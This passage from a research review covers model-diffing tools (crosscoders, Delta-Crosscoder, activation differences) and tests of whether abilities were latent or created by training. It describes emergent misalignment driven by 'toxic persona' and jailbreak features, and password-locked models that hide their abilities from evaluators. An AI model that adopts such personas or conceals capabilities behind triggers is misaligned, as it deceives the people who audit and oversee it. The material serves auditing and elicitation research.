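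They call the first complete shrinkage. In a simplified case, a concept has a strength of 1 in the tuned model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, and f is fixed at 1. Training sets each length d to minimize (s − d)² + 0.6d, where s is the concept's strength. The best length is s − 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The direction therefore has a length of 0.7 in the tuned model and zero in the base model, so Δ is 1 even though the base model represents the concept weakly. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 1 and 0.3, and Δ would be 0.85, too low to count as tuned-only.

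The other artifact is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept that both models have with either one shared feature or two separate features, one base-only and one tuned-only. The penalty adds up the lengths of the features' directions, so it is the same either way. A shared concept may therefore look like one concept that the tuned model gained and another that it lost. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and tuned-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

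One way to check whether a feature is really new is to take its direction in the tuned model and find the multiple β of that direction that best fits the base model's activations wherever the feature is active. This β is then divided by the β fitted the same way to the tuned model's activations. A ratio near zero means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error shows which artifact made a shared concept look new. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the error for the base model's activations, while a decoupled concept appears in the reconstruction, carried by other features.

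Their remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of keeping features sparse. It keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing length. A feature can then have a short direction in the base model without penalty. Splitting a shared concept into two features becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited places instead of one.

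They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The penalty-based crosscoder found 3,176 tuned-only features, but most failed the check. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer, most of which passed. These included features for harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings, and false statements by the user.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter to the chat model's behavior. They took the base model's activations, added selected features as they appear in the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features scored as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the penalty-based crosscoder,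 the same score didn't identify which features mattered.

However, 40% of BatchTopK's tuned-only features were active mostly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model has had little or no training on these markers, so a feature missing from its activations there might appear if the same conversation were written as plain text. Similarly, a base model can fail a prompting test because of the format.

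### Features that joint training overlooks

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss concepts that only one model has. Since every feature helps to reconstruct the activations of both models, training favors concepts that they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) measured this bias in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with 51 exclusive to each model. Every design they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. A crosscoder with features reserved for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept.

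It also produced more false positives, including some shared concepts that it reported as exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a difference does more harm than a false alarm. It is a worse tradeoff for deciding what was latent, because mistaking a shared concept for an exclusive one can make an ability the base model already had look like a product of fine-tuning.

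The bias toward shared concepts matters most after narrow fine-tuning, when the changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, make the difference between the two models a target in its own right. They set aside 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and add a loss term that only these features can reduce:

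loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j · (d_j(tuned) − d_j(base))‖²

To make the differences easier to find, they also have each model answer ordinary prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. That way, part of the training text contains whatever fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Some treated invented facts as true, some showed emergent misalignment, one gave clues to a secret word without revealing it, and one favored cats after training on sequences of numbers. They examined the three most lopsided features in each model and checked their effects by steering. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, while older crosscoders succeeded in six at most. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out, and every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths.

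They then added the features to the models as they were before fine-tuning. One feature made a model say that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before. Others produced misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment feature as a capability that was present but normally inactive.

The baking result is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation, because the experimenters had implanted the belief about ovens with synthetic documents, and it would be odd to say the original model already held it. A direction learned from the fine-tuned model contains thousands of numbers, so adding it can supply some of what fine-tuning taught. By contrast, adding the cat direction to the original model brought up dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so the original model could use the general topic but not the specific preference.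 Most of the starting models had also been through chat training, so these results are little evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that can be detected without a learned dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method, the Activation Difference Lens, that averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. One can then translate the average into words or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the average was added to the activations of a model with the preference for cats, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about cat coffee.

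The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent with these readouts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. The readouts reveal the subject of the training, but they are not evidence of whether the base model could already do what the training taught.

The traces are probably a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always favoring text about cakes. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. The study therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training. This warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, since its test models had the same kinds of narrow training.

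### The features behind emergent misalignment

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a single autoencoder to find out what changes when narrow training makes GPT-4o misbehave broadly. They trained it on the activations of the GPT-4o base model as it read pretraining documents. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car repair. The comparison had four steps:

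1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and record the average activation of each of the 2.1 million features.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose activation rose the most.
3. Add each of these to the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that cause the most misconduct while no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
4. Subtract the same features from the misaligned versions, and measure how much the misconduct falls.

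The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding the feature to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

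Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies a malicious character because this makes those answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other habits too. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe post-training as selecting a character, which leads to the same prediction.

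Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers also caused broad misalignment, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. The terms "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the test at that level.

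Because the autoencoder's dictionary came from the base model, the toxic persona feature must have existed before any chat training. The dictionary would also have had no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created, so the autoencoder could not have identified one. The conclusion that fine-tuning amplified existing features therefore follows partly from the choice of method. The steering results are more informative because they show that at least part of the misconduct depends on features the base model already had. But no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any misaligned version. For instance, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors.

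The experiment also does not show whether the base model was inclined to misbehave, because it steered only post-trained versions. The persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest something similar in OLMo, whose base model represented malice early in pretraining but rarely expressed it without a prompt.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended the search to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity.

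Using explanations of the features that changed most, they picked 126 features that seemed relevant and steered with each. Of these, 25 caused coherent misconduct. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, features chosen at random from those that changed most almost never caused coherent misconduct.

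A feature that can cause misconduct isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning uses. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had caused the most misconduct failed to correct the misaligned models across all three training subjects. Since fine-tuning began from chat models, a feature for jailbreaks may have formed during chat training rather than pretraining.

### Looking for the sources in pretraining text

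Vetter and colleagues also tried to find out what kind of text such features come from. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers used a million web documents from an open collection as a substitute. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated a feature. The top documents were often about villains, domination and abuse, though the sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject.

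This is a correlation. A feature that detects villains will respond to a story about a villain whether or not the model learned the feature from such stories. Testing the link directly would require pretraining the model again without the documents.

Vetter and colleagues ran a test that took fewer resources, fine-tuning on the documents they had found. Training on a feature's 1,000 top documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. For three features, they also turned documents into answers by adding a suitable question and cleaning up the text but keeping the original wording. This never produced coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

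The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and under 10% of its answers were incoherent. The misalignment rate was 4.0% with pairs inspired by random documents, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. The documents chosen for Gemma 3's feature also led to misaligned answers in Gemma 2, at a rate of 10.8%.

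Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role. Text in the form of an assistant's answers would do this well, while a web page about a villain would not. The experiment can't separate this from a simpler explanation, that models learn more readily from text another model wrote. Human-written answers with the same content would help distinguish the two.

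### What a list of features leaves out

The base model may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, replacing the base model's features with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. Substituting the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. Much of what makes the chat model different was therefore not in the dictionary, and someone searching it for a missing ability could easily have overlooked that part.

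A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. Suppose the base model has a direction for polite refusal, which is active when a clerk in a story turns a customer away. After chat training, the same direction is also active when a user asks how to build a bomb. Because the direction is inactive in the base model on such requests, the crosscoder may classify refusal of harmful requests as a tuned-only feature, even though training only changed when the direction is active. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method.

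The reverse mistake can happen when training connects existing features in a new way. If a base model represents both "this result looks wrong" and "start again", training could make the first trigger the second without changing either direction. A crosscoder would classify both features as shared and list no feature for the new behavior. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction may be an example, since it existed in the base model but caused backtracking only after fine-tuning.

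### Building the trained model out of the base model

Venhoff and colleagues designed constructive diffing to look for changes that a list of features would miss. They try to rebuild the trained model's performance from the base model and a few added parts. The share of performance they recover indicates how well those parts describe what training changed.

They first sort the trained model's reasoning into types of step. To do this, they train a very small sparse autoencoder, usually with 5 to 15 features, on the average activation of each sentence in the trained model's solutions. With so few features, the autoencoder has to group sentences by broad function, such as planning a step, calculating or stating an answer. The groups are fairly stable. When they retrained one of these autoencoders five times from different random starts, 93% of the features matched between runs on average.

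Next, they learn one steering vector for each type of step:

1. The trained model solves 9,794 problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and the base model reads the solutions.
2. Wherever the base model's top prediction differs from the token that the trained model wrote, the autoencoder labels the type of step from the trained model's activations.
3. Training adjusts that type's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the trained model's token more probable. A small extra network learns how strongly to add the vector at each position.

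In the finished hybrid, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder identifies a type of step from the trained model's activations, the corresponding vector steers the base model, and the base model generates the token.

The four RL-trained models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project (ORZ), and DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for the four distilled models. QwQ-32B was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, followed by the share of the gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid recovered on two benchmarks.

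| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Recovered, MATH-500 | Recovered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
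| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 29% |

The average recovery of 76% for the RL-trained models covers MATH-500, GSM8K and a third set of mathematics problems. The 11% that Venhoff and colleagues report for distilled models matches the average over MATH-500 and GSM8K alone. Including the third set lowers that average to about 8.5%.

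The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative because the RL-trained and distilled models of that size started from the same base model and reached similar scores. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 60% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 15% for the distilled model. It steered about 12% of tokens for the RL-trained model, compared with 23% for the distilled model.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model failed. The hybrid first got 1, rejected this as too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the correct answer of 17.

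### Does reinforcement learning teach only timing?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing steps. Tests on two of the RL-trained models support part of this conclusion. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in each. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap in the larger model and none in the smaller one. The gain therefore depends on both which vectors the hybrid uses and when it uses them.

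But the vectors don't come from the base model alone. They were trained to make the base model imitate the trained model's next tokens, so they may contain some of what the trained model learned from reinforcement learning. They have ample capacity for this. Each activation in the base model of ORZ-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, so even five vectors contain 7,680 trained numbers, and the network that sets their strength adds nearly 800,000 more. By comparison, Morris and colleagues recovered 70% of the gain from full reinforcement learning in a 7-billion-parameter base model by training only 392 parameters.

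The success of the vectors is still evidence that much of the ability was latent, for the same reason that the success of minimal training is. But the vectors could contain part of what training taught about how to carry out a step, so the experiment can't establish that reinforcement learning taught the model only when to use steps that the base model could already carry out.

The timing signal may also carry information about the solution. The trained model reads the whole solution at every step, and its activations reflect its own progress on the problem. With 15 types of step and 120 steered tokens in a 1,000-token response, the choices of type alone could carry up to about 470 bits, far more than needed to encode a numerical answer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied so sparsely, can't dictate correct answers. This is plausible because a label like "performing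 calculations" doesn't specify a number, but using few vectors doesn't prove it. The hybrid still limits the trained model's help much more than token replacement does, because the trained model never chooses the word when the two models disagree.

The recovery rates also limit how much the timing account can explain. For the two larger RL-trained models, the hybrids recovered only 50% to 60% of the gap on MATH-500 and 49% on the third set of problems. The smallest models had the highest recovery rates on MATH-500, but reinforcement learning had also added least to them (the whole gap for ORZ-0.5B was 9.3 points).

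Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a low recovery rate for distilled models could mean either that training taught new kinds of steps or that the search for vectors failed. The types of step were less useful in at least one case. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the hybrid effectively used only two vectors, "problem restatement" and "metacognitive markers", which accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH-500. A distilled model also copies its teacher's wording, and much of the effect of vectors trained to predict the next token may be to match that wording.

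The Llama result has some independent support, because Ward and colleagues' directions also failed to make that base model backtrack. In the larger Qwen models, the hybrids did close part of the gap from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to larger base models already being able to perform more of the teacher's steps.

One could test the timing account more directly by learning the vectors from the base model's own correct solutions, obtained through repeated sampling, and using the trained model only to determine when to apply them. If this hybrid recovered as much of the gap, the steps would have come from the base model. One could also train the same number of parameters on the same solutions and then run the base model without the trained model's guidance. If that worked equally well, a small change to the base model would be enough to supply the timing.

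## Checking the tests where the right answer is known

Venhoff and colleagues couldn't tell whether distillation had taught new steps or their search had missed steps the base model already had, and the other tests have the same problem. With an ordinary model, nobody knows independently of the tests whether a behavior was latent, so there is no way to measure how often the tests are wrong.

To check a test, researchers set up cases where they know the right answer. They hide an ability they know the model has, set a task it can't have learned, or teach it the parts of a skill but withhold the whole. The test gives a false negative if it misses an ability the model has, and a false positive if it indicates a latent ability that the model lacked.

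### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on good answers to prompts with the password and poor answers to prompts without it. The good answers usually came from a version of the same model with extra training on the task, and the poor ones came from a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. A model locked on coding, for example, writes poor code without the password, although it can certainly write better code. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without using the password.

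Supervised fine-tuning on good examples rarely failed to recover the hidden ability. A single example often recovered most of it in programming and mathematics, where answers are long. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject or kind of task usually restored the ability on others too, even when each had its own password.

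Poor examples made the test miss abilities the model had. With answers written by the weaker Llama-7B, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below its own true level, however many examples it received. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in a piece of code, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the researchers used examples from the model that had supplied the good answers for the lock, so the reference answers were apparently too hard for the locked model to imitate.

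Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers, but it failed to recover the hidden ability more often. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanation when the locked model's answers without the password were good enough. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at such problems, and so produced few correct answers to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model so that it wrote random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning failed completely. One of their methods drew 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. Repeated sampling would presumably fail on that model for the same reason. A likelihood test might fail too, since locking trains the model to give good answers a low probability without the password.

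Greenblatt and colleagues thought their models were poorly suited to testing prompts, because they hadn't tried to make the lock resist clever ones. *The Elicitation Game* compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on models with a tougher lock. The tougher lock is based on circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning got past the tougher lock. Steering therefore gave false negatives on both tasks, and prompting gave one on the programming task. Combining techniques seemed to help.

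A locked ability differs from one that nobody has brought out, because the locked model has learned to answer badly without the password. Every test has to overcome that training. An ordinary base model hasn't been trained to hide its mathematical ability, so prompting may miss less of that ability than it would in a locked model.

But fine-tuning may look better on locked models than it would elsewhere. The researchers had recently trained these models to do the task well, which may have left the ability unusually easy to find. The lock may also be fragile, since further training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task to see whether a late lock is easier to remove. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward,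 though the number was still small.

### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Checking for false positives requires an ability that the model can't already have. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming tasks built partly for this purpose. Its most unusual tasks come from Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. One kind of machine removes the front piece of tape and routes the robot according to that piece's color. Another adds a piece to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories, which the prompt explains, and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

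They concentrated on puzzles whose solution is a factory that accepts tapes containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After two stages of reinforcement learning, it solved them all.

Training worked because the researchers changed the reward partway through. When they used only an all-or-nothing reward, given to programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress because it never produced a success to reinforce. So they first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly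 100%.

The first stage gave the model partial credit but no solutions. The partial credit indicated which wrong programs were closer to working, and training on it moved the model to a point where it occasionally wrote a correct one. Each training step used 768 programs, so even at a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program would turn up about every 13 steps, and the second stage could build on that. Li and Liu call such a case barrier-crossing discovery.

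Even with partial credit, the model's success rate stayed at zero on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on the kind of puzzle. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model to master the target family almost completely, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a binary number did not.

With a budget of 128 attempts, this training counts as creation. The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can succeed even when the starting model has zero successes, because a more informative reward may let it start learning. Successful reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the starting model could already solve the problems.

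It is less certain how far the ability was beyond the model's reach. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate could still be as high as 0.023% at 95% confidence. At that rate, ordinary reinforcement learning would have found a correct program about every six steps, so its failure suggests that the true rate was much lower. Although the language was new and the whole solution was out of reach, parts of the solution may have been familiar, because the model had probably learned about pattern matching and state machines from ordinary programming text.

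### Pretraining without a subject

Specialized facts are easier to keep out of a model than general strategies, since a model can't deduce the result of a particular experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

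The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject but were otherwise as capable as the unfiltered one. They were also resistant to relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. When developers instead try to suppress knowledge after pretraining, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can usually restore it.

This seems to support using minimal training as a test. Training on one to a few hundred examples restored a locked ability, while an absent subject was hard to teach even with hundreds of millions of tokens. But these experiments differ in almost every respect, and the contrast is smaller when a single study covers both cases.

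*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model pretrained on text strictly filtered to exclude a subject with one that learned the subject and was then trained to unlearn it. The unlearned model caught up with an unfiltered model within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens on the subject. The filtered model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), among models with 1.8 billion parameters, one pretrained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and one pretrained without the relevant individual tokens needed 13 times as many.

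A ratio of 1.5 is too small to settle a case where the answer is unknown. Relearning speed also depends on more than what a model has already learned. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, compared with filtering alone, made the subject substantially harder to learn later. A behavior may therefore be slow to appear in fine-tuning because earlier training made it harder to learn, not just because the model saw little of it.

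The filtered models also show how prompting can give a false positive. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the models could use it. A tester who didn't know about the filtering might have concluded that the prompt had brought out latent knowledge.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a rule that would exclude this case. Under this rule, a model has an ability if a prompt can bring it out without effectively providing it. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary. The rule works well for facts but less well for a chat assistant's manner, because sample answers partly request that manner and partly supply it.

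### Teaching the parts and withholding the whole

Mathematical reasoning probably falls between these cases. A base model has seen a great deal of algebra, but researchers disagree about whether it could already combine that knowledge into long solutions. Qu's experiment with two operations on digit strings showed that a model can master both and still fail to combine them. Other researchers have built similar tests to find out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills.

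In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 operations on text, such as removing the vowels or doubling every character. Each operation had a meaningless name like "func_16", so the model couldn't guess the operation from its name. In a second stage, they trained separate copies of the model on single operations or on pairs, without showing the definitions. They then tested the copies on combinations of operations that they had kept out of the second stage.

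| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two operations | Accuracy, three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model hardly improved on combinations after training on single operations. Training on pairs did help with chains of three and even four operations, but only when it used reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, most of the model's failures on three-operation problems came from ignoring all but one operation or misunderstanding how the operations fit together. Afterward, it never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single operation.

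Repeated sampling widened the trained model's lead here, whereas on ordinary mathematics benchmarks the base model tends to catch up. On chains of five operations, a copy trained on both single operations and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. They suspect that other studies missed such gains because those studies used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts.

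The starting model could also solve many of the two-operation problems with enough attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore started from problems the model could sometimes solve, and what it learned carried over to longer chains it could not solve before. A tester using the same sampling budget for both would have called the ability latent for chains of two operations and absent for chains of five.

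Training on pairs of text operations raised accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 17% to 35% for problems with three numbers, but only in a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown. A model that had not learned them failed completely.

### The same score with different prospects

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies of invented people to separate two skills. One is recalling facts from training, and the other is finding new facts in a passage that comes with the question. The combined task requires both. For example, the passage names the new chief editor of a magazine, and the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is to give the partner's occupation.

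They taught some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B both skills and others only one, then trained every copy with the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 questions that combined the two skills. Accuracy nearly doubled in the copy with both skills, including on questions about relationships that no earlier question had covered. Copies with only one skill did not learn to generalize well.

Before reinforcement learning, two further copies that had learned directly from a small set of combined questions scored about as well as the two-skill copy. They gained almost nothing from the reinforcement learning, so a tester could not have predicted from the starting scores alone which model would improve.

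In the two-skill copy, the gain from reinforcement learning persisted at 512 attempts per question. When a model had first learned from combined questions, its starting version caught up by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning created a mechanism that was "functionally absent" before. That inference is too strong, because the two-skill copy already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on their novelty, which shows that the combined skill was present but weak and unreliable. As few as 50 combined examples improved it significantly with any of three training methods, so a minimal-training test would probably have classified it as latent.

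*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides an even sharper case of equal scores. Its problems use arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers. In some, the model must find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backward. The researchers taught copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to work forward, to work backward, or to choose between the two at random, and all three scored about 80%.

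After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copy leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it lacked. The copy with both methods reached at least 95%, mostly because it had learned which method suits which problem. In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the copy when to use each method, as Venhoff and colleagues propose for reasoning models. This was possible only because the copy already had both methods.

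### Controlling everything the model has read

Except for the filtered models, most of these experiments started from models whose pretraining history was unknown. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what the models had seen. They checked every step of each solution as well as the answer, which rules out lucky guesses.

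In one experiment, the pretraining problems required 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the score with a single attempt but never the score with 128 attempts. The base model solved problems of 11 to 14 operations only occasionally, and training on these raised the 128-attempt score both on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard for the model did not have this effect.

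Another experiment varied how often a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in pretraining. Pretraining included only the simplest problems in that setting, with two operations each. Later reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' reasoning over to the new setting when these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

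This experiment comes closest to measuring how much must already be present for reinforcement learning to build on. It also shows that finding a behavior in the pretraining data isn't enough to call it latent, since the models with 0.1% exposure to the setting still couldn't build on it. The 1% figure probably won't hold for other models. A larger network may learn from much rarer examples, and very few subjects make up as much as 1% of ordinary pretraining text.

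### From toy tasks to large models

The results on combining skills are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but almost never enabled models to combine them. Training on single operations failed in the same way in the experiment with text operations. However, Sun and colleagues trained a model on separate parts of a programming task that involved simulating bouncing balls. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined those parts, up from almost none. They suggest that programs can often be combined by joining modules, while mathematics requires a new plan. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, and recommends it over training on the skills alone.

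*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' results. Ma and Anand had models of up to 32 billion parameters write programs by combining simple functions. A handful of supervised examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach the models to combine functions, and reinforcement learning then didn't enable deeper combinations. Model size can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results may differ because Ma and Anand's supervised stage taught combination, while Yuan and colleagues' taught only single operations, which left more for reinforcement learning to add.

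Some of the pattern appears in larger models and on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains mathematics problems so a model needs the answer to one to solve the next. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on either the original problems or chains of two.

| Model size | Original problems | With chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
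| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on shorter chains helps with longer ones at every size. But models of all four sizes already solved many of the longer chains without that training, so this experiment can't show an absent skill appearing, as the one with text operations did. Large models will often have this problem because they are trained on so much text that researchers struggle to find a task where they can control the model's exposure to both the parts and the whole. For example, nobody can list the component skills of competition mathematics, so researchers can't teach them to a model one at a time.

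The kinds of error probably carry over to other models and tasks better than the numbers do. A prompt that contains the missing knowledge will mislead a tester whatever the model's size, and repeated sampling will miss any ability that ordinary responses never show. But testers have to measure the number of examples needed to unlock a model, or the ratio between relearning and learning, again for each kind of model and task. Each of these studies covers only a few abilities, which is enough to show that an error can happen but not to estimate how often it does.

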